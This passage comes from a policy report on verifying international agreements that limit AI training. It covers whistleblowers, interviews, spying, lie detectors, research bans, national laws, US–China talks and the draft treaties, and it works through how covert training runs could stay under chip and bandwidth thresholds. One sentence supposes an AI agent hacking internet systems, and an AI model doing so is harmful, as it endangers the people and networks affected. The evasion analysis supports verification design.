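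An owner might also send data past the taps, for example as radio signals or small fluctuations on the power lines. Cankaya thinks blocking such leaks completely is unrealistic and would aim to keep them below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, leaking a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but leaking a short password would take less than a second. The scheme also needs a device that removes hidden signals from permitted traffic. The most advanced one he knows of is a reprogrammed commercial network switch, and he writes that nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant version a treaty would probably require.

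Funding for this work has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-based methods in general. A single large datacentre costs thousands of times as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the development has to happen in sequence, so governments that wait for a crisis may not have time to complete it. If they had to start verifying an agreement at short notice, they would depend at first on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, because these need no new technology.

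## Monitoring people and research

Informers, interviews and spies would still matter even after the technical methods were ready, because only people can reveal a project whose hardware looks like everyone else's. Outsiders would not notice ten H100s in an office, but the people running them know what they are for. Monitors can encourage those people to come forward, interview them, spy on them, or notice when they leave their usual work.

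### Whistleblowers

The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, as well as relatives who help them or might suffer for it. Confidentiality agreements would not bind these whistleblowers. They could report anonymously, and the parties would offer them asylum, travel documents and a safe route abroad. The draft also suggests paying them. They could take evidence to the treaty's monitors or directly to a foreign government, and punishing them for either would violate the treaty.

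Whistleblowing would work best against a company, because an employee could report it to a government that wants to enforce the agreement, then collect a reward and go on living at home. A government that is secretly breaking the treaty has little reason to respect the clause on whistleblowers, and it can threaten the relatives they leave behind. Baker and colleagues note that success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A group of five friends is small and its members chose one another, so the most likely informer is somebody just outside it, such as a partner, a flatmate or a sixth person who declined to join.

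Monitors also have to deal with false reports. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If one in a thousand became the subject of a mistaken or malicious report each year, monitors would have 70 false leads. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows at most 20 inspections of suspected sites in any one country each year. Inspectors might therefore be unable to follow up every tip about the United States or China.

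The companion draft lets a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The MIRI draft requires consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory, though the other would probably take a refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Interviews and espionage

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on something close to them. They could compare the answers, and a state hiding a bigger project would have more answers to keep consistent. Five people form 10 pairs whose accounts might conflict, while 150 people form 11,175. The state can reduce the risk of conflicting accounts by giving everyone the same cover story or by telling most of them nothing.

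The researcher's own government may send someone to oversee the interview. That protects the researcher from threats and bribes, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of a government official. United Nations weapons inspectors had this problem in Iraq in January 2003, when the first scientists they approached in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the scientists' reluctance was not evidence of hidden stockpiles.

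A company's employees have less to fear, and a government that supports the treaty can make lying to inspectors a crime. Inspectors would probably never interview the five friends unless one of them had worked in the field.

Intelligence agencies can monitor AI projects without anyone's cooperation by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. State projects are the best defended, but only a few states have them, and agencies already watch those states. Companies are usually easier to penetrate. A team of five friends would be easy to spy on once identified, but identifying it would be almost impossible.

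Secret evidence is also hard to share. An agency that shows other governments a stolen document may expose the person who stole it. A government that receives shared intelligence is usually not allowed to pass it on without permission. A spy's evidence may therefore convince one government while the others have nothing they can check.

### Watching where experts work

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Monitors could look for similar gaps in AI research, but leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. People who obeyed an agreement banning the research would also stop publishing.

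Monitors would then learn more from where experts work than from what they publish. The MIRI draft would have monitors track where people with relevant experience are employed, and the companion draft would also have them track those people's whereabouts. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

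Monitors could keep track of 5,000 people. If a tenth of them changed jobs, retired or fell ill each year, monitors would have 500 cases to look into. A state that moved 50 of its best researchers to a military base would have to account for them, though it could give them jobs at a lawful laboratory as cover or train newcomers whom nobody was watching. A company would find it harder than a state to hide its hiring. The five friends could keep their jobs and work in the evenings. They might never have worked for an AI company, and the drafters estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

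### How the number of insiders matters

The formula for sampling a datacentre's jobs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also works as a simple model of leaks, where n is the number of insiders and p is each one's independent chance of revealing the project in a year. If p is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one insider reveals the project within a year is 99 per cent with 500 insiders and 5 per cent with five. Five hundred is realistic for a large project, since OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors. A smaller core team might be enough, though. David Luan, then head of Amazon's research on human-level AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

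| Insiders | 1% chance each per year | 0.1% chance each | 0.01% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

Replacing staff with AI agents moves a project up the table, to a lower chance of exposure, but that chance rises the longer the project runs. If five friends each had a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing their project, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 40 per cent. For a team of the same size that needed only two years, as Byrnes's might, it would be about 10 per cent.

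The 1 per cent is an illustration, and for some states it is far too high. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it under an organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the West learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

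One such defection among 30,000 people in about 15 years is a rate of roughly 0.0002 per cent per person per year. Many of the staff did not know the real purpose of their work. If only a tenth did, the rate among them was about 0.002 per cent. At that rate, 500 insiders would have a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project in a year. This is a crude estimate from one case, but that case, a powerful state breaking a treaty on its own territory, is close to the one an AI agreement would face.

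The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and kept its purpose from the public until August 1945. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and at least two other people at its Los Alamos laboratory passed information to Soviet intelligence. Monitors would need only one source like Fuchs, so a rival government may still know about a project that is hidden from the public.

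Small groups leak too. The Gunpowder Plot to blow up the English Parliament began with five men in May 1604. By October 1605 there were thirteen, and an anonymous letter warned a member of the House of Lords. The scientist He Jiankui, by contrast, kept his attempt to create gene-edited babies from the public until November 2018, although several American scientists knew of his plans. A journalist exposed the work after finding documents in a register of clinical trials. Cases like these cannot show how often small groups are exposed, because historians never hear of the ones that kept their secret.

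The model's assumption of independence is also wrong, because insiders share an employer, a police force and often a set of beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that a state controls its staff so well that nobody talks, and an even chance that each insider has a 2 per cent chance of talking in a year. Each insider's average chance of talking is still 1 per cent, but the chance that 500 insiders expose the project falls from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, while for five people it stays just under 5 per cent. Shared loyalty or fear can therefore remove much of the advantage that monitors expect from a large staff, without making a small group easier to expose.

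### Restricting the research itself

Monitors who cannot find a small group can still try to keep it from getting a method that works. The research restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cover four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
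- distributed training methods that would let someone build a superintelligence outside monitored sites, and training methods designed to evade the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last two are meant to keep chip production easy to monitor and to stop hidden datacentres from becoming harder to detect. An international office would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish.

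Research on particular applications would remain legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft names medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The companion draft has broader restrictions, which cover any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Either draft would probably cover the brain-like design that Byrnes expects, since the MIRI drafters name brain-inspired AI as something they might restrict.

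The line between an application and a general advance would be hard to draw. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which looks like an application. Barnett estimates that their experiments also used only 1/250 of the compute at which the draft starts to require approval for a training run. An official reading the research proposal could easily have allowed it.

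Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report a restricted discovery made by accident. The international office would add interviews, employment checks and auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also examine medium-sized training runs for methods missing from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This check would catch only people who use their discovery in a run they declare.

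The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice a large research effort, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different kind of AI. They rely partly on most scientists wanting to obey the law and keep their jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, relied on similar motives when it gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful jobs to discourage them from weapons work.

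A ban would probably slow the field considerably even if monitors rarely caught anybody, because a secret group would lose its funding, access to conferences and most of the colleagues who might correct its mistakes. That loss would be severe if Hanson is right that useful technology needs thousands of small insights, but if the world is only a few ideas away from Byrnes's method, the ban would come too late to help much.

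### Lie detectors

Interviews would be far more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying. Shulman and Armstrong hoped that reliable lie detection could help verify an AI agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists lie detectors among the "silver bullet" technologies that might expose covert projects, and favours speeding up their development. In the group's scenario, a leader who plans to cheat eventually needs an excuse for refusing a lie detector test.

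Present technology is a long way from that. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reviewed the available methods, including eye tracking, radar, thermal cameras that record skin temperature and lasers that measure heart rate. It judged most of them unproven and none mature, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2021). The polygraph, which records signs of stress such as pulse and sweating, could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concerned a specific incident, but it was not useful for screening people or testing them from a distance. JASON thought least of voice stress analysis, remarking that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could still make people more truthful if they believed it worked.

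Screening researchers with lie detectors is difficult partly because few of them would be violators. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 researchers work on a forbidden project, and that a test judges both liars and honest people correctly nine times in ten. It would flag 9 violators and 499 honest researchers, so fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. The results are more informative when an incident limits the number of suspects. If chips vanish from a warehouse to which 20 people had keys, and two of them are thieves, the same test would flag about as many guilty people as innocent ones. Lie detectors would therefore be more useful for following up a discrepancy in the chip accounts than for finding an unknown project.

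Some people can also beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. Even a perfect detector would reveal only what a person believes, so an engineer who wrongly believes the model is a permitted product would pass. Inspectors would have to test the officials who gave the orders, and a government could refuse. AI may help researchers build much better detectors than the ones JASON reviewed, but an agreement that starts before those exist has to work without them.

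### Civil liberty, openness and abuse

The MIRI drafters concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers, monitors training runs and gathers AI hardware in a few places. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit the new powers, they propose defining them narrowly and sharing control among several states.

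This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. Others would have to accept surveillance that might last for decades as protection against a danger they doubt. Existing surveillance won't reassure civil libertarians either, since many of them already object to it.

The penalties make the unclear boundary of the ban more worrying. The drafters suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Faced with such penalties, careful researchers would avoid much lawful work. The drafters try to limit this by having the international office answer questions about what is allowed, but the same office could change the definition of restricted research.

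Scientists would lose some of their freedom to publish, and the public would lose information. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the critic who wanted to penalise the spread of new methods pointed out that the transformer and most other advances had spread when researchers gave their ideas away. Someone on the project's side replied that such limits would make it harder for outsiders to judge the dangers of AI and developers' safety claims. The critic answered that the main reason to want a well-informed public was that it might demand an end to the research. That makes sense for someone who wants a complete ban, but if an agreement lets some development continue, people outside the companies need enough information to challenge a bad decision.

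American courts have never settled how far such limits can go. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Governments might also misuse the methods against each other and their own citizens. Interviews would give American and Chinese officials a chance to recruit the other side's best researchers. Having an official from the researcher's own country in the room reduces that danger but makes the researcher less likely to speak freely. A lie detector that works on treaty violators would also work on dissidents. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the technology has downsides and wants researchers to develop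 it openly, so that no government or company controls it. Open development would let other people check the device and use it on their leaders, but it would not stop a police state from using it on prisoners.

Baker and colleagues would verify only very large projects, so their methods leave ordinary researchers alone but would miss the five friends. Any system meant to find the friends would have to examine very many innocent people. If 10 million people with some knowledge of AI took a lie-detector test that wrongly flagged only one honest person in a thousand, about 10,000 innocent people would come under suspicion.

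The best argument for restricting research is that it might make searches of home computers unnecessary. The MIRI drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers if better algorithms made them dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict several thousand specialists now. This is a reasonable trade if the restrictions work, but if they fail, governments will have the same reason to search private computers and fewer published papers from which to learn what to look for.

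## Rules in force and agreements proposed

No country has adopted the MIRI drafters' restrictions on chips and research. As of December 2026, no international body has the authority to inspect a datacentre to find out what its chips are computing. The annotated draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that nuclear negotiators had an advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty assigned it duties, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own inspectorate.

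The existing rules are national or European, and most rely on self-reporting, in which a developer tells an authority what it has done. An outside audit is more demanding because someone else examines the developer's records or models, though usually only those the developer hands over. In an inspection, officials enter the site and choose what to look at. Of the three, only an inspection is much use against a developer that is trying to hide something.

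### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must then keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

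About 790 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and training Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute. The threshold is therefore well below the compute used to train frontier models, but far above what a few friends could afford.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model through the developer's own interface, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts. It can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers amount to a compulsory audit, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not expressly allow officials to enter a datacentre. Other European product rules let national authorities enter a company's premises, but those rules apply to goods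 on the market, so they would not cover a secret training run.

The Act also leaves out the projects that matter most to an arms-control agreement. It exempts military and national-security uses, and generally does not apply to research on a model before somebody sells it or puts it into service. A government laboratory could train a model of any size without telling the Commission. These exclusions are reasonable in a product-safety law, but they leave European officials with no legal reason to look for a covert project.

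### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

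All developers above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire an auditor. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Reaching the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 7,900 H100s, again at 40 per cent of peak speed. Even some leading models may be close to the threshold. If GPT-5's training took a fifth as much compute as Grok 4's, as Epoch AI estimates, it took almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match GPT-5 a year later with a tenth of the threshold amount. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every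 year, but changing them requires a new law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also adopted a frontier-AI law. A state can penalise a company that does business there, but it has no authority to send inspectors into datacentres in other states or countries.

California's penalties go up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's up to $3 million for repeated ones. Amazon's site at New Carlisle cost about 35,000 times the Californian maximum, so the fine would hardly deter a company determined to hide a project. California's protection for employees who report serious dangers is more useful for monitoring, because those employees might tell the state about a training run that the company had left out of its reports.

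### Export controls and the location of chips

American export controls are the only major rules in force that restrict hardware. They apply to every controlled chip that leaves the United States, however small the order. The best chip that Chinese buyers can now get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s.

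Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington learns from a shipping licence which company will receive the chips, but not who later rents them or for what.

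Export controls come closer to international inspection than the other rules do, because American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check that the goods are where the licence says they should be. In China, they can do this only with the commerce ministry's cooperation. The officials check where the chips are and who owns them, but they cannot tell what the chips have computed. Enforcement can also miss much of what a rule prohibits. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

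The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required a location check on exported controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would have had to report any chip that was not where it was supposed to be. These rules would make large-scale smuggling harder, but they would be an odd basis for a treaty, because they would give the United States information about chips abroad without giving China any about the far larger number in America.

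Such controls can also change with politics. HeadTopics reports that President Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. Such a delay is a sensible way to keep a commercial lead, but it would make little sense in an agreement that limits what anyone can build, because old chips can still train a forbidden model.

### The White House accord

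On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is not enforceable in court. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

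An outside auditor with access to a company's records might still notice that the company is wrong about its own safeguards, even if it reported in good faith. But a company that wanted to keep a training run secret could leave it out of those records. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the accord, so they have not committed to helping an auditor compare a developer's account of its computing with their own.

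The accord has no compute threshold and applies only to its signatories, so it would cover neither a new American company with a hundred thousand chips nor the five friends.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in America. China's commerce ministry confirmed this in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

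*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the two countries' talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless, but to negotiate a limit, the two governments would have to agree on what it covered. Neither announcement sets a limit on training, chips or research.

The next meeting was due by November. Early that month, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for November. By early December no account of its results had been widely reported, and it is not clear that the meeting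 took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because satellite images can't show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply pressed a button.

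The incident channel is more practical, but it has no announced starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the governments also haven't said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country.

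California already collects some reports of this kind, but they go to a state office, and the 15-day deadline is long if an AI agent is operating out of control in a foreign hospital's network. A national duty to report would take modest effort to set up. It would also give the two governments some practice exchanging information about AI that neither can easily check.

The two governments may not be willing to go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allow, though he thought dialogue could help to build confidence. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An inspectorate with a right to enter American datacentres would surely count as such regulation.

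### Two draft treaties from MIRI

The proposals go much further than the rules in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The drafters admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they deliberately set the thresholds low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the agreement, people could keep using it, but nobody could train a similar model from scratch.

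The United States and China, the first members of the governing council, would each keep the right to check compliance by their own means. A state that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement would face sanctions, visa bans and a cut in its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt the project.

The companion draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same two thresholds and adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on "post-training", meaning any further training of a finished model. Every model that existed before the treaty counts as finished. Without this rule, a developer could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training to the best model of 2026, which might make it far more capable than a new model trained with the same amount.

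A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to send the code and an estimate of the compute to a new International Superintelligence Agency before starting. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

The draft sets its hardware limit at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Any larger group of AI chips would have to move, within 120 days of the treaty's start, to a declared site that inspectors could reach within about 12 hours from an international airport. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Smaller groups could stay where they were, as long as nobody combined them, moved them around to avoid inspectors or used them for forbidden training.

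Under these limits, a company could break the treaty with chips it had no duty to declare. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months.

A group of 16 chips could also break the main ban by running for about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Five such groups in separate offices could do it in one year, if they lost little by working apart. The draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one group if they work together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. But the distributed training described earlier needs an average of only 3.2 gigabits a second for a model with a trillion parameters. The five offices would still break the rule because their chips work together, but the speed of their connections would not reveal it.

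The draft handles falling compute needs better than the laws do. The agency's director could lower a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the 15-member council approved it by a majority. This avoids a new treaty every time algorithms improve, but it also lets the other members outvote the United States and China on a matter that both regard as vital to their security. Neither seems likely to agree to that. The two-member council in the other draft is less fair to everyone else, but its adoption is much easier to imagine.

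The companion draft allows the other parties to take "Protective Actions" in response to a proven violation, after a process for settling disputes. It compares the creation of a single superintelligence by a country outside the treaty to a mass nuclear attack, and says that states must treat it accordingly.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let development continue, but slowly. Axios quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries move towards superintelligence without racing each other in secret. Because this would limit the speed of progress, regulators would have to keep deciding how fast was too fast, and could not rely on a single figure like 10²⁴ FLOP.

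Compliance is harder to check under Plan A than under a ban. Under a ban, a big training run in a declared datacentre is a violation in itself. Plan A allows licensed companies to do such runs, so monitors must establish whether the new model is better than the rules allow and whether the improvement came from more chips or from a cleverer method.

In return, monitors would have much more to examine, including published research as well as the jointly audited datacentres. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so outsiders could check their work. Thousands of academics reading a company's methods might well notice something a small team of officials had missed. They could not help monitor a secret company or ministry that published nothing.

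Plan A would gather chips in a few known places, partly so that its threat to destroy a violator's datacentres is easier to carry out. But any chips the violator had hidden would survive an attack on its declared ones.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project rather than wait for a treaty. The rivals might begin with spying, then use hacking to quietly spoil a training run, and finally attack the datacentre or its power supply. Each state would know this and hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the position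 of the leading powers.

The scheme needs no signed agreement or inspectors, and it applies even to countries that would refuse both. It also has no threshold, so each government judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, and two governments may judge very differently. The authors recommend that states make clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, and that they build datacentres away from cities.

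The strategy then depends entirely on national intelligence, which has to find nearly all of the project without access to the site. Finding one hidden datacentre out of twenty is enough for an inspector to prove a violation, but sabotaging it would remove only a twentieth of the computing power and warn the owner that the others could be attacked. Sabotage works best against a single enormous site, which is also the kind that would be easiest to verify under any treaty.

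To stop terrorists and other small groups, the paper proposes keeping the means out of their reach by tracking AI chips much as states track nuclear material, building location checks into the chips, and guarding the weights of dangerous models. It does not rely on threats of bombing, which are pointless against a group nobody has identified. The proposed controls are much the same as those in the MIRI draft, but each state could apply them for its own reasons, without admitting a rival's officials.

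The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training and some research | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | A coalition led by the United States and China, and each by its own means | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Companion draft | The same, and the location of chips | Also 10²³ FLOP for post-training and 16 H100e for undeclared chips | A new international agency | A dispute process, then "Protective Actions" |
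| Plan A | The speed of progress | Set by regulators over time | Each side audits the other's datacentres, and outsiders read the research | Destruction of datacentres |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance through AI | Each state's own judgement | Intelligence agencies | Sabotage, and in the end attack |

### What each could catch

A rule can cover very small projects without providing any way to find them. The next table compares the smallest project that each rule or proposal covers with the smallest hidden project it could plausibly detect. The times assume that chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the last column is a rough judgement.

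| Rule or proposal | Smallest project covered | Smallest hidden project it could plausibly detect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 8 H100s for a year (basic duties) or 790 (systemic risk) | None, unless the model reaches the market or somebody talks |
| California and New York | 7,900 H100s for a year | None, unless somebody talks |
| US export controls | One controlled chip | A diversion of some thousands of chips, with luck |
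| White House accord | Any project at the six companies | One that appears in the records an auditor sees |
| US–China dialogue | None | None |
| MIRI's two drafts | One H100 for about ten months | A private site with some thousands of H100e; a state might hide far more |
| Plan A | Nearly any AI chips outside audited datacentres | Similar to MIRI's drafts |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Whatever a rival finds threatening | A single site with about 100,000 H100e, or a smaller one that a spy reveals |

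The MIRI drafts and Plan A have similar entries in the last column because they would use the same registers, inspectors and spies. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent state could hide about 1.5 million H100e, which is a concern for both. A lower threshold in the treaty would not change that estimate.

Only MIRI's drafts clearly cover the basement case, and only on paper. The training run Byrnes imagines would use about 2×10²² FLOP, twice the amount that would require approval, so his small team would be breaking the law if it didn't seek approval. But its ten H100s would be below the limit of 16, so inspectors would have no reason to visit. According to the companion draft, this limit is twice the one the book calls clearly safe. Lowering it to eight would force the team either to declare its ten chips or to sell two and finish the run on the other eight in about ten weeks.

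## How much certainty an agreement needs

No current AI rule or proposal would let monitors find every violation, and no arms treaty has done so either. Governments have still signed treaties when they expected to notice serious cheating in time to respond. Writers on AI agreements most often compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons, and in both cases other states failed for years to see the full size of at least one secret programme.

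### Two hidden programmes

The material for a nuclear bomb normally comes from a large and unusual plant. Germs for a biological weapon can be grown in an ordinary vaccine factory, and a state that keeps one small sample can grow a new stock after destroying the old one. A trained AI model is more like the germs, because anyone with one copy can make as many more as they want.

Iraq hid a very large nuclear programme even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors regularly visited its declared site at Tuwaitha. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq deliberately reduced its reliance on foreign suppliers, which also left fewer purchases for outsiders to notice. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, value the equipment and staff that Iraq used between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. They estimate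 that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, though NTI, an American non-profit, gives a total of about 7,000 people.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991 and had to accept inspections. In April, Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear material, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors then found a uranium factory that put the country 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a news report from the time, credits an Iraqi defector, an engineer, with revealing that key parts of the programme had almost entirely escaped detection, including a large set of calutrons, machines that separate uranium with magnets. American analysts had thought Iraq would not use calutrons, because the United States had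 found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

Analysts could make the same mistake about AI by assuming that nobody would accept the extra cost of spreading a training run over many small sites.

The Soviet biological programme lasted longer. It expanded soon after Moscow signed the 1972 convention. Pasechnik's defection revealed its scale in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have followed up the earlier suspicions about Sverdlovsk.

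A private group can also escape notice, though it may fail for other reasons. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill, and the police learned what had happened only after the sect's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The sect's technical mistake prevented harm, but an AI agreement cannot rely on similar luck.

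### Telling a weapon from ordinary technology

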